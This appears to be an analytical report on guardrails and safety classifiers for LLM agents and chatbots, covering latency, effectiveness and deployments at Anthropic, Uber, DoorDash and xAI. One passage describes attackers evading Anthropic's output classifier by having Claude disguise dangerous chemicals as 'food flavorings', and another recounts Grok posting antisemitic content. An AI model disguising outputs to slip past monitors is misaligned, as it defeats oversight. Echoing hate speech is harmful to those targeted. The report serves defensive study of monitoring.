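The factor applies to one unusual setup. The agents and the guardrails used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so the timings probably include network delay and any queues there. The paper does not specify whether the timed queries were ordinary or toxic. Toxic queries would trigger more corrections and make the guardrails look slower than in normal use.

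The method of checking affects delay even more. A 60-millisecond output classifier would add 0.36 seconds to a workflow with six outputs, or about 1% of a 30-second run. Guarding only half of the agents would save less than 0.2 seconds. An operator with a slow guardrail suite should therefore consider switching to a classifier before leaving some agents unguarded.

### What the effectiveness figures leave out

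The paper gives no absolute toxicity rates, only changes relative to full guarding. It also does not state whether a fall of 4.76% is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original rate. The table uses invented starting rates to show how the two readings differ.

| Non-toxic outputs with full guarding | After a fall of 4.76 points | After a fall of 4.76% of the rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
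| 98% | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| 80% | 75.2% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 47.6% |

The starting rate matters more than the unit. If 98% of outputs were non-toxic with full guarding, a 4.76-point fall would more than triple the number of toxic outputs, from 20 to about 68 per 1,000. If the starting rate were 50%, the same fall would increase toxic outputs by about a tenth.

The results also omit the toxicity rate without guardrails, so they do not show how much the suite reduces toxicity. Suppose 93% of outputs were non-toxic without guardrails and 98% with full guarding. Selective guarding would then lose nearly all of the improvement while still adding about half of the delay. If only 50% were non-toxic without guardrails, selective guarding would keep about nine tenths of the improvement.

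The suite allows three correction rounds, but results for each round are also missing, so it is unclear whether the moderate and strong rewrites were worth the extra time. Other experiments on repeated correction mostly favour one or two rounds.

The paper does not name a separate tool for scoring the final outputs, so the same guardrail suite probably scored them. If so, a toxic passage that all eleven checks missed would also count as non-toxic in the results.

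A language model generated the toxic test queries, following instructions to write content that "flirts with toxicity" without being too blunt. One example outlines a story in which a lord rules through fear and publicly humiliates the leaders of villages that resist. The suite could flag the resulting story for violence, although many operators would accept such violence in dark fantasy. Results on such queries can help compare two ways of guarding a workflow, but they do not predict how much toxic text an ordinary user would receive.

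The workflows are also simple. Another chain of language-model calls generated all 30 in the dataset, for tasks such as writing recipes, choosing clothes and summarising news. The researchers describe them as research systems unsuited to stand-alone use. They applied CAIR to a more complex example from a software tutorial, with three supervising agents and five workers, but tested only the rankings there, not the guardrails.

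An agent's influence can differ from its risk of producing toxic text. One test query asked for a short document with a figure and no web search. Of the five agents that took part, CAIR ranked the two supervisors first, then the agents that make charts and take notes, and the document writer last. Guarding only the top half would have left the document writer unguarded. A supervisor can have great influence by choosing the next agent, but an agent that writes several paragraphs has far more opportunity to produce toxic text.

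### The missing comparison with a final check

Giloni and colleagues compared selective guarding with guarding every agent. Many operators would first consider checking only the final output, but there seems to be no published test that compares this option with the other two for toxicity.

Checking only the final output would probably be faster than selective guarding. Based on the average timing figure above, and assuming six agents that take equal time, a final check would multiply the workflow's time by about 1.2, compared with 1.6 for guarding half of the agents and 2.2 for guarding all of them. It would also examine every text that reaches the user, whereas selective guarding can leave the last agent unguarded.

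The sequential results are weak evidence that a final check would preserve most of the effectiveness. Late agents ranked highly in those workflows, so CAIR's top half often included the last one, and effectiveness did not fall. But CFI also favoured late agents, and its effectiveness fell by 11.75%. Another team could run the comparison using the CAIR code and workflow dataset that the researchers published.

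*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents safety guards for AI agents, argues for checking just before the final reply, because checking every tool call would add delays that accumulate and make the agent noticeably slower. The guard receives a record of everything the agent did, so it can judge the reply in context. This check suits an agent that only gathers information and writes an answer, but it cannot undo a tool call that has already happened, such as posting an abusive message on a company's social media account.

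### Why intermediate text can matter

Toxic text can also affect the agents that read it later. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated online discussions from 200 starting posts. They ran each discussion twice, once with an agent that replied with hostility and once with one that replied constructively. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both versions.

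When the later agents could read the whole conversation, their replies had an average toxicity of 0.269 after a hostile reply and less than 0.001 after a constructive one. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored their replies from 0 to 1. The researchers instructed one agent to be hostile, so the experiment measures how toxicity spreads after it appears, not how often it appears.

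Some systems save space by giving later agents a running summary instead of the whole conversation. A summary might report that a discussion has become heated without repeating the insults. All the summaries in the experiment scored below the usual threshold of 0.5, so a classifier would have flagged none of them. When later agents received both the summary and the message they were answering, their average toxicity was 0.168 higher in the hostile version. When they received only the summary, the difference was 0.012, so most of the effect came from the messages.

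Cleaning each toxic message before storing or summarising it reduced the difference from 0.168 to between 0.003 and 0.007. This is good evidence for checking text before it enters a shared conversation or memory. The comparison with cleaning finished summaries is harder to interpret. The reported difference fell to 0.024 even though every summary already scored below the threshold, so a rewriter that changes only text above the threshold should have had almost nothing to change.

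Wang and colleagues also tested an output filter with another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The filter reduced the average toxicity of the last reply from 0.121 to 0.020, but across all later replies the hostile version still scored 0.061 higher. In one appendix, the filter replaces toxic messages before the system stores them, but in another it acts on the last reply, so the result cannot show whether checking the final output is enough.

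Research on privacy also shows that a clean final output can hide a problem. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined 4,979 runs of two-agent workflows that handled sensitive information. In 41.7% of the runs, the final output was clean but a message between agents or an entry in their shared memory contained information that the task did not require. The figure depends on a strict rule that counts passing an unnecessary medical detail to another agent as a leak, even if no outsider receives it. Whether an insult between agents matters also depends on what the system does with it.

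El Yagoubi and colleagues then tested a filter on internal messages and memory in 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4% of runs, but leaks in the final output barely changed, from 8.2% to 8.1%. The task success rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because agents no longer received information they needed. A toxicity rewrite could cause a similar failure if it softened a customer's threat before the message reached the agent that alerts security staff.

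### The cost of frequent checks

Other guards for agents can check calls frequently without doubling a workflow's time. *StepGuard* (2026) tested a guard model that inspected every call in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. Each inspection took 600 milliseconds, and an average task had 4.22 of them, for a total of 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time.

*QuadSentinel* (2025) compares three guards on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. The slowest, GuardAgent, writes and runs new code for every check. The next table lists these results beside the estimate for Fujitsu's suite.

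| Guard | Time added to the unguarded run | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| *StepGuard* | 8% | Calculated from its share of total task time |
| *QuadSentinel* | 33% | Measured |
| ShieldAgent | 62% | Measured |
| GuardAgent | 124% | Measured |
| Fujitsu's suite on every call | About 124% | Calculated from the saving, assuming equal guarding times |

The first four guards check for unsafe actions more than toxic language, and the tasks differ, so the table can't be used to rank them as toxicity guardrails. The same check also adds a smaller percentage to the running time of a slower task. Still, the wide range of added delays shows that a check's design can matter as much as the number of calls it covers.

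An operator can also limit which checks run on each call. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a system that examines user inputs, tool calls, tool results and agent responses, and runs only the checks relevant to each event, in parallel. These checks target manipulated instructions and agents that exceed their authority, but a toxicity guardrail could work the same way. An orchestrator's choice of the next agent would not need eleven toxicity checks, but a reply to a customer might.

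Some intermediate checks could add almost no delay. If one agent passes a draft to another, the second can start work while a classifier checks the draft. The workflow would still have to wait for the result before sending an email, publishing a post or saving the text to memory.

For toxicity, choosing checks by what happens to the text therefore makes more sense than choosing them by an agent's influence alone. The final output needs a check because the user receives it, and text that triggers an outside action or enters lasting memory needs one before that happens. In a trip planner, a list of museums that only the next agent reads could go unchecked if the finished itinerary is checked. If the planner also emails hotels, each email needs its own check before the agent sends it.

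## What live services report

Live services have to check real conversations while users wait, and the companies that run them publish only part of what they measure. The best-documented systems guard against something other than toxic chatbot responses. They are still useful evidence about computing needs and delay, because a classifier that detects weapons advice needs about as much computing as one that detects insults.

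### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers would not block an insulting response. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may discuss. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to write example conversations based on the rules and trained the classifiers on them.

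The first generation of Anthropic's safeguards used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the response. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the two classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, they cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's ordinary users. The increase was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

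### A probe on every exchange

Attackers later found they could get past the output classifier by having Claude disguise its responses. In one attack, Claude called dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looked innocent to a classifier that examined only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which examines the response together with the prompt. The exchange classifier was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing than the first design, so Anthropic looked for a way to screen ordinary traffic with less computing.

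Their solution was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations. These are the values the model computes while generating each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

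The system uses a moving average of recent scores because a single odd token could push the score up. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to exp(score), using the averaged score. A token that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. The weighting does not solve the opposite problem, in which a sentence sounds harmful until its last few words.

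When the averaged score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This stage still uses the probe's score because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the two together stopped more attacks than either did alone. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

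### What the 40-fold saving is measured against

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a check normally scores real traffic without changing what users receive. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

The table compares the four designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

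| Design | Computing, relative to the first design | Refusals in live traffic | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then stronger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

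The 40-fold reduction in computing is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of any design in the table. Relative to the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Much of it comes from a first stage that uses almost no computing. In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier used about a third as much computing per exchange as the second and passed 10% of traffic to it, so the first classifier accounted for 77% of the total computing.

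Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% of what the model itself needs. This estimate is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, although the month-long test used Sonnet 4.5. Opus models generally need more computing than Sonnet models, so the same checks would probably add more than 1% on Sonnet.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, but that figure was an increase in refusals, measured on a small sample. In the table, which uses Anthropic's newer version of the first design, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two designs in between refused less than the final one. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so some of the refused queries may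 have been real attempts to get weapons advice.

Neither Anthropic nor Cunningham and colleagues report latency, and it cannot be calculated from the computing figures. The probe should add almost no delay, but the stronger classifier could pause 5.5% of exchanges while it decides. Cunningham and colleagues do not specify whether text keeps appearing during that check. If it does, users would notice the check only if the system stopped the response.

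A toxicity guardrail with the same design might also refuse more often. Few people ask Claude about nerve agents, but insults, slurs and heated arguments come up in ordinary conversation, and people disagree about which are acceptable.

### Uber's latency target

Uber's *Persona Guardrail* (October 2026) reports latency in much more detail. The guardrail keeps customer-facing agents to their intended jobs, for example by stopping a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice. Its output rules also cover harmful responses and the disclosure of confidential information. But Uber's tests focused on attacks and requests outside the agent's job, so they do not measure how well the guardrail catches toxicity.

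Uber's guardrail checks each request before the agent starts and each response before the user receives it. Uber set a target of less than 100 milliseconds at P90 for each call to the guard model. Models on OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services could not consistently meet it because of network and serving delays, so Uber runs an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on its own hardware.

Several design choices keep the calls short:

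- The model answers with one token, either "allow" or "block".
- About 93% of the input is the same for every request, mainly instructions and policy, so the system processes that part once and reuses the result.
- The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.
- The system rejects inputs longer than 4,096 tokens before they reach the graphics processor.

In load tests at 5 to 50 requests a second on a single accelerator (a processor for running AI models), the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was about 60, well within the target. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 at 30 requests a second. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application, and each exchange needs two calls.

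Uber's paper also gives a median of 95 milliseconds for the same model, in the test Uber used to choose between models. Uber does not explain the gap between this figure and 20 milliseconds. It says its new serving software cut latency by about 30%, which is too little to account for the gap, so the two tests probably timed different things or used different inputs. An operator who copied only Uber's choice of model could easily end up closer to 95 milliseconds than to 20.

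Uber passed over the fastest model in its selection test, Qwen2.5-3B (median delay 81 milliseconds), because it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, compared with 99% to 100% for the model Uber chose. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were slower than the 30-billion-parameter one, at about 170 milliseconds, because they use all their parameters for every token.

Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows less than 2% of those it should block. On Uber's benchmark, which includes many deliberately difficult cases, the figures were 3.6% and 4.7%. To label live examples, Uber has a stronger model classify them without access to the guardrail's decisions, then has reviewers examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. The method is sound, but the paper does not give the number of examples, so the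 margins of error are unknown.

The limit on input length affects 2.1% of production traffic, which is more than the share of legitimate interactions that the guardrail wrongly blocks. The paper does not explain what users see when an input is too long. If the application blocks these inputs, some people with long but harmless requests get no answer, but if it lets them through, anyone can avoid the check by exceeding the limit.

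### DoorDash checks messages between people

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, runs a cascade called SafeChat that checks messages between customers and delivery workers specifically for abusive language before the recipient sees them. People write these messages, so the system cannot ask a model for a politer version. The messages are also probably much shorter than a typical chatbot response.

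*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a DoorDash moderation system whose first version had three stages. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model examined the rest, and a slower, more precise model received the last 0.2%. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million examples from this system to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two stages. The classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, most of them in less than 300 milliseconds. Messages it flags can take up to three seconds.

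The precise model scores each flagged message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content, so DoorDash can match its response to the severity, which a yes-or-no check would not allow. Pereira explains in her 2026 talk, also called *SafeChat*, that the system masks swearing and delivers the rest of the message, but blocks insults entirely. After a threat, it also offers the recipient a free cancellation.

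The talk gives different figures from the 2025 article. DoorDash now handles more than 4 million chat messages a day, and it required the small classifier to respond in less than 100 milliseconds at P90. Fewer than 10% of messages go on to the language model, where each call takes 2 to 10 seconds. The share greatly affects cost, since 0.2% of 4 million messages is 8,000 calls a day and 10% is 400,000. DoorDash may have changed the system between the two accounts, or Pereira may have given a looser upper limit in the talk.

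The accounts also disagree about the free moderation service. The 2025 article describes it as low-latency, but in the talk Pereira says it takes seconds and is too slow for chat. Neither account names the service or gives a measured time.

DoorDash learned from customers' and delivery workers' complaints that its small classifier had passed some abusive messages containing abbreviations as safe. The language model might have understood these messages, but it never received them. DoorDash retrained the classifier on more such examples and was using the ninth version by the time of the talk. It also added a score for disrespect because many people complained about messages that were rude but not threatening or obscene.

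DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity safety incidents fell by 50% after it introduced SafeChat. In the talk, Pereira describes a reduction of roughly the same size in incidents caused by verbal abuse. A drop in incidents is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than a count of blocked messages, because it measures what happened to people. But the comparison is before-and-after with no control group, so other changes at DoorDash could have contributed. The classifier's recall also can't be calculated from the drop, because some incidents start on the phone or at the door.

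### An earlier guardrail for schools

*Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production* (Niknazar, Haley and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail for an education platform used by US schools. The guardrail labels text as appropriate or inappropriate for pupils. Inappropriate text includes racism, explicit content and subjects the developers considered too sensitive for young children, such as divorce. The training data consisted mostly of questions a child might ask a chatbot, so the accuracy figures are a weak guide to how well the guardrail would judge a chatbot's answers.

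The platform required a median latency of 1 second for texts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, at 50 requests a second, and 3 seconds for texts of up to 3,000 tokens. These targets are much looser than Uber's. The guardrail originally returned its verdict with 16 labelled scores for attributes such as insult, violence and religion. To save time, the developers switched to a short code that omitted zero scores, and cut the instructions from 397 tokens to 100.

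The shorter format reduced recall from 80.8% to 74.2% and the false-alarm rate from 7.6% to 6.4%. These percentages fit a test set of 120 inappropriate and 172 appropriate texts, in which case the shorter format missed eight more inappropriate texts and wrongly flagged two fewer appropriate ones. The drop in recall could be partly due to chance, but a school might reasonably prefer the longer format despite the added delay.

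The guardrail uses a trained version of Mistral 7B. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, the untrained version had a median latency of 570 milliseconds in batches of eight, or about 14 requests a second. Meeting the target of 50 requests a second would take about four of these processors. Niknazar and colleagues timed simulated batches, with ten runs for each setting. They published no latency from classrooms and did not report how many texts the live service flagged.

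If software cannot interpret the short code, the developers suggest rerunning the check with the longer format. Few requests would need this, so it would mainly raise tail latency.

### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok can post public replies on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on July 7 accidentally restored old instructions. Under those instructions, Grok was not to worry about offending people and was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok tended to join in.

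xAI noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 and began to investigate. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. If "morning" also meant Pacific time, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew of the problem. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok appeared to stop posting text that afternoon but continued for a while with images.

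That evening, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The wording suggests an output guardrail, but it could also describe new instructions to the model or a temporary block on certain words. xAI later gave more detail about the cause than about any check on Grok's posts. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new instructions. News From The States reports that xAI also introduced more monitoring and new procedures before releases.

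PolitiFact asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech and received no reply. Lawmakers asked the company in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) what processes, if any, it used to reduce the risk of its models promoting hate speech, and requested a written answer by August 11, 2025. None of these accounts establishes whether Grok had an output check before the incident, how the new check works, how much delay it adds, or how much it catches.

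Even so, the incident is a good argument for checking outputs separately from the model. The faulty instructions that changed how Grok wrote would not have affected a classifier that examined each post afterwards. Delaying a public reply by a second or two for a careful check is also less disruptive than delaying a live conversation.

A sudden change like this one also makes average toxicity rates less useful, because a chatbot that is almost never toxic in normal use can become toxic in many conversations at once after a bad update. An operator who tracks the share of flagged responses every few minutes could notice the jump and undo the update, even if the classifier misses many individual posts. Testing the guardrail after updates also seems worthwhile, because Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that software bugs could let attacks through however good the classifier was.

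### Why a refusal rate does not reveal misses

An operator can count its refusals exactly, but the count does not show how many harmful responses the check missed. The table gives three hypothetical cases in which a guardrail flags 500 of a million responses, the same share that Anthropic's system flags.

| Harmful responses in a million | Harmful responses flagged | Acceptable responses flagged | Recall |
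|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 450 | 50 | 9% |

The refusal rate is 0.05% in every row. The guardrail in the last row misses 4,550 harmful responses, but an operator who reviews only its flags would be impressed, because nine in ten are correct.

To find misses, someone has to examine responses that the guardrail passed. If reviewers read 1,000 of them at random and find nothing toxic, the true share of toxic responses could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a million responses, that could mean up to 3,000 misses, six times as many as the guardrail flagged. Larger samples would narrow the range, but Pereira found that reviewers become careless when they have much more than 1,000 examples to label.

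The companies also use other methods, but each finds only some of the misses. DoorDash's complaints come from people upset enough to report a message, whereas a chatbot user who receives a mildly insulting answer may just close the window. Anthropic pays people to attack its system, which is a good way to find weaknesses that determined attackers could use, but these attacks do not resemble ordinary conversations. Uber's reviewers start from disagreements between two models, so they are less likely to find toxic text that both models accept.

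Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as toxic. *After It Works*, QCon AI's description of a talk about DoorDash's moderation platform, describes the difficulty of checking decisions when there is no clear correct answer. DoorDash judges its system partly by whether the number of incidents falls. That works for a delivery company that records complaints and cancelled orders, but a chatbot operator may have no comparable record of harm.

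Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic, Uber and DoorDash describe systems that their own staff built and consider successful, and a company whose guardrail was slow or missed a lot would have little reason to write about it. The failures that become public tend to be spectacular ones such as Grok's, which outsiders could read. There is little public information about ordinary chatbots that are occasionally rude to a customer in a private conversation.

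### No published counts of correction rounds

None of these operators publishes how many correction rounds it runs on toxic responses, and no other live service appears to either. Anthropic's classifiers and Uber's guardrail block what they flag, and neither company describes asking the model for another answer. The school guardrail returns a verdict, and the application handles the next step. xAI has not explained what happens when Grok drafts a post that fails its check.

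DoorDash's platform lets its teams set a number of retries for when a language model returns its scores in the wrong format. Each retry repeats the check on the same message. If the message is abusive, DoorDash masks or blocks it and leaves the sender to decide whether to write a politer one.
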